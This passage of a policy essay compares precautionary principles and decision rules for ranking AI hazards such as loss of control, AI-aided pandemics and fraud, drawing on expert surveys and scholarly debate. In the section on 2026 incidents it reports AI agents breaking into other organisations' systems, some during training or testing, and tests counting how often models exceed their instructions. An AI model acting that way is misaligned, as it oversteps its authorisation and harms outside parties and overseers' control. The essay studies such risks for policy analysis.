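Tokson's claim that most AI experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more seems to come from the 2023 survey round. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents in that round gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. His claim is wrong for the main version, which had a median answer of 5 per cent, and at best barely right for another. It is also barely right for the 2024 round, in which 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question.

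Even then, this is a majority only of those who replied, and nine in ten did not, so the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The Harvard audience shows how much selection can matter, because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already.

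The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, the researchers' typical estimate gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the researchers were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Most people would expect similar answers, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart.

Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale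 damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud could meet that definition without threatening humanity's survival.

Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for his fellow researcher Roman Yampolskiy. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

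Surveys of this kind are reasonable evidence that competent people take the danger seriously, which is roughly what courts have required of a credible threat. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in wanting policymakers to ignore them. But the surveys are poor evidence of how large the danger is, and because they concern AI as a whole, the government can't use their estimates as the risk of one company's training run.

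Experts can also agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely the danger is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

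### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. There is more now, because AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and one attack involved about 700 of them. Testers can also run a model through the same simulated task many times and count how often it exceeds its instructions. This gives an observed frequency for one of Tokson's component events, an AI system pursuing a goal by means its operators did not want.

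That frequency applies only to the task the testers chose. A rate for real incidents is harder to calculate, because it requires knowing how many agents ran without trouble and how many incidents went unreported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's reporting duty has gaps, and mentions two more incidents from May and June 2026 that became known only later.

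People can't observe how often human extinction happens, so forecasters can't base its probability on past frequency. They have to reason from the fact that AI agents sometimes break rules to the chance that humans permanently lose control, and people disagree most about that step.

The new evidence should still move people's estimates. Suppose such incidents are three times as likely if AI will eventually prove catastrophic as if it won't. Someone who started at 10 per cent should then move to 25 per cent, and someone who started at 0.38 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Their estimates would still be far apart, and they would probably also disagree about the factor of three. A sceptic could say that developers found the failures and paused some of their training, as engineers usually do when a product goes wrong.

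### Bounded uncertainty and break-even analysis

Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can usually count past cases, and where they can't, they may face only bounded uncertainty, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of disaster. A very narrow range is nearly as useful as a single figure, while a range of 1 to 99 per cent is almost as uninformative as no range at all. He suspects that AI may be one of the rare cases of Knightian uncertainty. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from it in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

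Some economists deny that people are ever unable to assign a probability to a danger. Milton Friedman argued that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, whether or not they admit to having any. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this argument to officials, who are making a bet even when they decide to do nothing. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

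Sunstein's reply seems right. If the government requires safeguards, an observer could infer from the two-state table that the government puts the probability of danger between 2 and 57 per cent, but would learn nothing about how dangerous AI is. But Phillips-Robins is right that officials are still making a bet when they refuse to name a figure. If they name one, others can check whether their policy is consistent with it.

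Officials facing bounded uncertainty can use break-even analysis, working out what would have to be true for a measure to be worth its cost. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say where. Officials should adopt it because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In another, a new technology costs society $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, so they should not ban it.

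The method can also help when the lowest benefit is below the cost. Suppose the $100 million rule is meant to prevent a possible loss of $5 billion. The rule breaks even if it reduces the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points, because 2 per cent of $5 billion is $100 million. Officials who are confident that the rule would remove a risk of 5 to 10 per cent can adopt it without deciding where in that range the risk lies.

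### When extinction is in the range

Sunstein accepts that the method fails if the ranges of possible harms and benefits are both wide enough. The harm from a technology might be anything from zero to $900 billion, or even extinction, and its benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion. Without probabilities, officials can't tell which will be larger.

Regulators could try to put a price on extinction. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion. At that price, a $100 million rule breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by one in six million. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether a rule reduces the risk or raises it by helping a reckless rival. The calculation could therefore justify almost any restriction on AI, or almost any measure to speed it up.

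The training decision has the same problem. In the two-state table, a pause is better than safeguards if the probability that AI is dangerous is above 57 per cent. If the losses from dangerous AI were 100 times as large, that threshold would fall to 1.3 per cent, and if they were 10,000 times as large, to about 0.013 per cent. The threshold falls towards zero as people put a higher value on humanity's future, so the decision comes to depend more on that value than on anything researchers find out about AI.

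The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem with climate change. Under common assumptions about people's aversion to risk, a probability distribution with fat enough tails makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend almost its entire income on removing the danger. Economists can avoid this by capping the loss, but Phillips-Robins points out that the answer then depends heavily on where they put the cap. He suggests that officials should become more sceptical as the claimed benefit of a measure grows, since a claim to save billions of lives is less believable than a claim to save ten. This is a good defence against invented catastrophes, but it is less useful for AI, where the danger has a plausible mechanism and the experts disagree.

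### Opposite policies from the same ignorance

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Tokson that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI precisely. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, while Tokson concludes that governments should regulate it now. The lack of a precise estimate alone doesn't support either conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the principle that a state must justify limits on freedom, and Tokson relies on the maximin rule.

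Both also make claims about risk that are hard to justify given their ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader of their essay objects that nobody can be confident restrictions raise the risk if it can't be estimated. The same objection applies to Tokson, whose argument depends on regulation reducing the risk.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to settle whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that governments should fund research on AI risks and monitor how people use AI and how it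 fails. This is sensible, although the danger from AI, unlike an asteroid's path, depends partly on what developers do next.

Meanwhile, they want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They describe many of the measures, such as early warning systems, duties to report accidents and protection for whistleblowers, as "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. Tokson could support all of these. But "no regret" here means only that a policy is better than doing nothing, so the policy could still have a very large regret in Savage's sense. If AI is about to cause a catastrophe, protecting whistleblowers will probably achieve much less than a pause.

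The case for other resilience policies depends on how likely superintelligence is. Publishing powerful models would spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but it would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now. Since this makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly unlikely, they too rely on a rough probability.

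They also expect that any system prone to disastrous mistakes would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it an important one. The incidents of 2026 count against this to some extent, because some agents attacked outside organisations while still in training or testing.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but calls for a stronger justification for measures that respond to undemonstrated harms, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. It argues that limits on releasing models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. Over such limits, it favors screening orders for synthetic biological material and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

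These are good defences against criminals and terrorists, whether or not the attackers use AI. They would help less if a catastrophe permanently ended human control, because people could not recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the U.S. government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, for which there is already evidence.

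### How agencies could proceed

Phillips-Robins addressed his proposals to U.S. government agencies, which follow the White House's Circular A-4 when comparing a rule's costs and benefits. The 2003 version suggested that an agency that lacked data might defer its decision, but noted that delay has costs too. Phillips-Robins would amend the circular so that agencies estimate catastrophic risks in numbers and state how uncertain the estimates are. If the case for a rule relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to make a convincing argument in words.

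He would have each relevant agency report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, including experts' estimates of those risks and proposals for reducing them. Agencies could not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. He rejects maximin partly because different policies often have equally bad worst cases, as they can in the training decision.

His approach would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, because the public could see what an estimate was based on and challenge it. It would also prevent officials from treating an unknown risk as zero, which is Tokson's main concern. But it would not make the estimates more reliable, and an agency required to publish a figure might give a guess more authority than it deserved.

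*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build the capacity to govern AI before they know what it will be able to do. The argument requires only a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as thoroughly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Hiring experts and setting up institutions would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, because it costs little compared with a ban and leaves most later choices open. A government still needs a rough idea of how likely and how close the danger is to decide how much to spend on preparing and when to move from preparing to restricting AI.

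## Which AI hazards each version puts first

A government that decides to prepare for AI risks also has to choose which risk to spend money on first. Precautionary principles and decision rules are ways of choosing between actions, so a hazard comes first only if the government has a measure against it that ranks above the other available measures under the rule. People often compare the hazards themselves instead, weighing extinction against fraud or discrimination.

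Suppose the government can afford one of four equally expensive measures. The figures are illustrative, and losing control of AI counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as dangerous AI in the earlier tables.

| Hazard | Loss | Chance | Measure | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1,000 | 2% | Outside testing, which lowers the chance to 1.9% | 1 |
| AI-aided pandemic | 300 | 2% | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which halves the chance | 3 |
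| Fraud | 10 | Certain | More investigators, who halve the loss | 5 |
| Forgone benefits of slow drug approval | 8 | Certain | More reviewers, who halve the loss | 4 |

Loss of control would rank first among the hazards, because it has both the largest loss and the largest expected loss (2 per cent of 1,000, or 20). If officials instead ranked the measures by the loss they prevent, the testing would come last, because it hardly reduces the danger. Under the weak principle, the government should hire the fraud investigators.

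The order can also change as the government spends. Sunstein notes that further precautions may achieve less or cost more than the first ones. A second round of hiring that halved the remaining fraud would prevent a loss of only 2.5, so the drug reviewers and the DNA screening should come before it.

One measure may work against several hazards. If the outside testing also halved losses from fraud, it would prevent 6 in all and rank first instead of last. Arbel and colleagues expect lawsuits over present harms to expose faulty systems before they do wider damage, and they think fear of catastrophe will bring money and political support to laws that also cover discrimination. It therefore makes sense to look for shared measures first, but some measures, such as hiring fraud investigators, do little about loss of control.

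### Hazards that a measure can remove

The simplest case has one hazard and one measure that removes it completely. Let *L* be the loss if the hazard is real and *c* the cost of the measure, which the government pays either way.

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* | *c* |
| Do nothing | −*L* | 0 | −*L* | *L* − *c* |

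Under maximin, the government acts if *L* is greater than *c*. Under minimax regret, it acts only if *L* − *c* is greater than *c*, so *L* must be more than 2*c*. The government pays the cost *c* even when the hazard is real, so acting then saves only *L* − *c*.

For a measure that costs 10, the two rules disagree only about losses between 10 and 20. The loss from an AI catastrophe is far greater than 20, so the government would act under either rule. The rules also agree about a harm that is already happening. The hazard is known to be real, so only the column in which it is real applies, and the government should act whenever *L* is greater than *c*.

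Suppose there are several hazards, each costs the same to remove, and the government can afford to remove only one. Under maximin, it assumes that all of them are real and removes the one with the largest loss. Under minimax regret, it removes the same one, because the most it could then regret is leaving the second largest in place. If it removed any other, it could regret leaving the largest.

Both rules therefore put extinction ahead of fraud or discrimination, however likely each is. If extinction were a loss of 1,000 and fraud a loss of 10, a government following either rule would remove the risk of extinction first, even if the chance of extinction was one in a million and the fraud was certain. A government that compared expected losses would instead remove the certain fraud first whenever the chance of extinction was below 1 per cent.

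### Measures that only lower the odds

Few AI safety measures remove the risk of extinction. Testing and limits on access make a catastrophe less likely, but the worst outcome is extinction with or without them. Maximin over outcomes compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it does not favor these measures. If the cost of testing counts even in the worst case, maximin implies that the government should not pay for it. This is a problem for Tokson's argument, which used maximin to support rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe without removing it.

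A free measure would avoid the problem. According to Manski, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If testing were free and sometimes prevented a catastrophe, doing nothing would be such an option. But if testing costs anything, doing nothing is better whenever the AI would have been harmless, so this principle no longer rules it out.

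Minimax regret has the opposite fault, because it treats a test that prevents one catastrophe in a thousand the same as one that prevents nearly all of them. With either test, there is some possible state in which testing would prevent a catastrophe, and a government that had not tested would then have a regret of *L* − *c*. Under this rule, it should therefore test whenever *L* is greater than 2*c*, just as if testing always removed the hazard.

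The rules give different results for the four measures in the first table. Under maximin all four tie, because control of AI might be lost whichever one the government buys. Under minimax regret the government should buy testing, even though testing prevents less expected loss than any of the others. The largest regret for testing is 300, if a pandemic occurs that DNA screening would have prevented. For each of the other measures it is 982, if a loss of control occurs that testing would have prevented.

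### Two roads to extinction

The rules also give a strange answer when two hazards could each cause extinction. Suppose an engineered pandemic and a loss of control could both kill everyone, and the government can afford to remove either danger but not both. Under maximin it has no reason to remove either, because the other could still end humanity. Minimax regret gives these figures:

| | Neither is real | Only loss of control is real | Only the pandemic is real | Both are real | Largest regret |
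|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | *L* − *c* | *L* − *c* | 0 | *L* − *c* |
| Remove loss of control | *c* | 0 | *L* | *c* | *L* |
| Remove the pandemic | *c* | *L* | 0 | *c* | *L* |

Under this rule, the government should do nothing, because it would regret paying to remove the wrong danger even more than doing nothing. If money no longer matters once everyone is dead, the three options tie. Either way, the rule does not rank removing one of the dangers above doing nothing, even though removing one would leave one fewer way for humanity to end.

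If the government could not remove the danger of a pandemic, then under minimax regret it should remove the danger of losing control of AI whenever *L* was more than 2*c*. Discovering a way to remove the pandemic danger would then make it stop removing the loss-of-control danger, which is another case of a new option changing the choice between old ones. If the government could remove both dangers, it should do so when *L* is more than 2*c* under maximin, or more than 3*c* under minimax regret.

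### Describing states by probabilities

These problems arise because each state specifies what will happen. A state can instead specify how likely each outcome is, and the government can then compare average results. Manski does this for medicine, where a state specifies the average result of each treatment in a population but not what happens to each patient.

Suppose officials believe that the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 is somewhere between 0.01 and 10 per cent, and that safeguards costing 20 would halve it. In the worst case, a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is 100 without safeguards and 70 with them (50 from the remaining danger plus the cost of 20), so officials should adopt them under maximin. They should also adopt them under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 30 without safeguards and about 20 with them. The highest cost worth paying is 50 under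 maximin and about 25 under minimax regret, again a difference of about a factor of two.

The problem of the two roads to extinction can also disappear. Suppose the chance of extinction is at most 10 per cent from loss of control and at most 5 per cent from a pandemic. The two risks are independent, and removing either one costs 20. In the worst state, the expected loss is about 145 if the government does nothing, 120 if it removes the pandemic risk and 70 if it removes the risk of loss of control. Both rules then favour removing the risk of loss of control.

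This solution requires officials to set a ceiling on the probabilities. If either danger could be as likely as 100 per cent, extinction would again be certain in the worst state whichever one the government removed. So for officials who can't dismiss figures like Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent for AI, and are equally unsure about pandemics, the worst state is almost as bad whichever danger they remove. An average is also harder to accept for humanity than for a health service with thousands of patients, because humanity can go extinct only once.

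Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Because the rule is based on probability, testing counts as progress, and so does removing one of two dangers. Frequent AI harms and forgone benefits matter only if they change the chance of such a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, claiming that even if the far future matters most, many other projects rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value.

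### When catastrophes use up the budget

Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes and has no idea how likely any of them is. It also faces as many lesser hazards, ranging from bad to extremely bad, with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 per cent. It can eliminate any hazard, but only at a high cost. Under maximin it would spend heavily on eliminating the catastrophes. After paying to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for the extremely bad hazards, including those with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He concludes that a poorly informed society could impoverish itself just by following the rule.

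An AI regulator could likewise spend its whole budget on loss of control and engineered viruses and never address the fraud that citizens report every day.

The example fits a society that applies maximin to each hazard separately. If it applied the rule to its whole budget and could not afford to eliminate every catastrophe, it would face the problem of the two roads to extinction. Some equally bad catastrophe would always remain, so it would have no reason to eliminate any of them, or to deal with the 90 per cent hazards, which don't affect the worst outcome. This reading avoids the ruinous spending but doesn't help the society set priorities.

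A hazard with a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50 has an expected loss of 45. Under the weak principle, eliminating a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 should come first only if its chance is above 4.5 per cent, assuming that both cost the same to eliminate. Officials who have no estimate of that chance could reserve part of the budget for hazards with known odds, but they would need a reason other than maximin for the amount.

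### The five versions compared

The table shows what each version puts first when the hazards are loss of control, an AI-aided pandemic, frequent AI harms and forgone benefits.

| Version | What comes first | Frequent AI harms | Forgone benefits | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Loss of control and the pandemic | Covered, but behind catastrophes | Last | Irreversible harm to everyone outranks other harm, and delay is not itself such a threat |
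| Super-strong | No single hazard, since a ban on the system covers every harm it might do | Enough for a ban if significant | Not counted | The ban itself will do no significant damage |
| Weak | The measure that prevents the most expected loss for its cost | Often first | Counted as a cost | Rough probabilities and finite losses |
| Maximin | The hazard with the worst outcome, usually loss of control | Behind catastrophes | Last, unless delay could end in catastrophe | One hazard is worse than the rest, and a measure can remove it |
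| Minimax regret | The hazard where the wrong choice would cost most | Behind catastrophes | First if larger than the losses | Losses and benefits fit on one scale, and the list of options is fixed |

The strong principle does not rank hazards. The Wingspread Statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, so as worded it calls for precautions against a faulty medical system as much as against a system that might escape control. Defenders of the strong principle put catastrophes first because of a further argument, usually that nobody can recover from ruin. A super-strong principle needs no ranking, because one unresolved danger is enough to bar a system. But barring a new system does nothing about fraud that people commit with existing ones.

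Loss of control and an AI-aided pandemic often appear together as catastrophic scenarios, but a precautionary principle can rank one above the other. Testers can check whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, so a developer might meet the burden of proof on that point but be unable to show that anyone could control the system. A strong principle would then stop the training because of the risk of losing control. Under the weak principle, the pandemic may come first, because DNA screening and better-prepared hospitals are available now and would also help against outbreaks unrelated to AI. Under maximin, loss of control comes first if some people would survive the pandemic. If nobody would, both hazards could end in extinction, and maximin ranks them equally.

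The versions disagree most about forgone benefits. Arbel and colleagues give several reasons to put preventing catastrophe ahead of even very large gains. Some gains bring harms, as when economic growth displaces workers. Human life is already extremely valuable, and people would probably keep innovating without highly capable AI. Regulators could also relax the rules in an emergency, for example if an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity.

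The last reason is the weakest, because a country that had not developed an AI system could hardly build it in time to stop an asteroid. Arbel and colleagues reply that a small gain in readiness for uncertain dangers can't justify leaving every risk unregulated. Their reply is a fair defence of licensing but a poor defence of a long halt, which would reduce readiness much more.

### Whether frequent harms can add up

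All these comparisons treat frequent AI harms as limited in size. Kasirzadeh (2024) questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by distinguishing "decisive" catastrophes, which a superintelligent system causes suddenly, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions and services people depend on, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

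The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, badly secured household devices give criminals a way in, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments can't restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

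One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, and the world's economies did recover. The trigger in the scenario is also an enormous disaster in itself, and the smaller harms do more to explain why people fail to recover from it than why it happens.

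Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes that bodies in each sector monitor disruptions and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify how much disruption would be too much and leaves computer simulations to later work, so the paper describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also claims there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but this is weak evidence that it is likely, since both could be very unlikely.

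But if the hypothesis is right, the order of priorities changes. Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for harm that spreads through a whole system, and some frequent AI harms would then qualify. Under the weak principle, measures against those harms would count for more. In the first table, if halving fraud also lowered the chance of a collapse with a loss of 1,000 by a tenth of a percentage point, the investigators would prevent an expected loss of 6 instead of 5.

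The change is larger under minimax regret. If there is a possible state in which the investigators would prevent a collapse, the largest regret of choosing the testing rises from 300 to 987, while that of choosing the investigators stays at 982. Choosing the investigators is now slightly better by this rule, whereas before it was much worse. Under maximin, an accumulative collapse is one more way extinction could happen, so the government has even less reason to prevent any single one.

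The ranking of frequent harms would also change. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm of AI could contribute to a collapse. A bank that wrongly refuses loans harms its customers but probably does not make a power cut harder to survive. Fake emergency messages and insecure devices might make it harder, so they could deserve attention before harms that now have more victims.

### What people say about the danger

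Surveys about extinction give only indirect evidence of whether the public would accept these priorities. Arbel and colleagues cite two American polls from 2023. Rethink Priorities found that 9 per cent of people thought the risk of extinction from AI was moderate or higher over the next ten years, and 22 per cent thought so over the next fifty. YouGov found that 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

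The polls measure people's beliefs and worries about the risk, not their preference for precaution. Someone with a sick relative may want AI developed quickly despite thinking the risk is high, while others may see no reason to take even a low risk. The survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported comes closer, because it covered their views on slowing development, but support for slowing down doesn't show how much people would give up for it. To measure that, a survey would have to ask about specific trade-offs, such as how many years' delay to a new cancer treatment people would accept in return for halving a 2 per cent risk of extinction.
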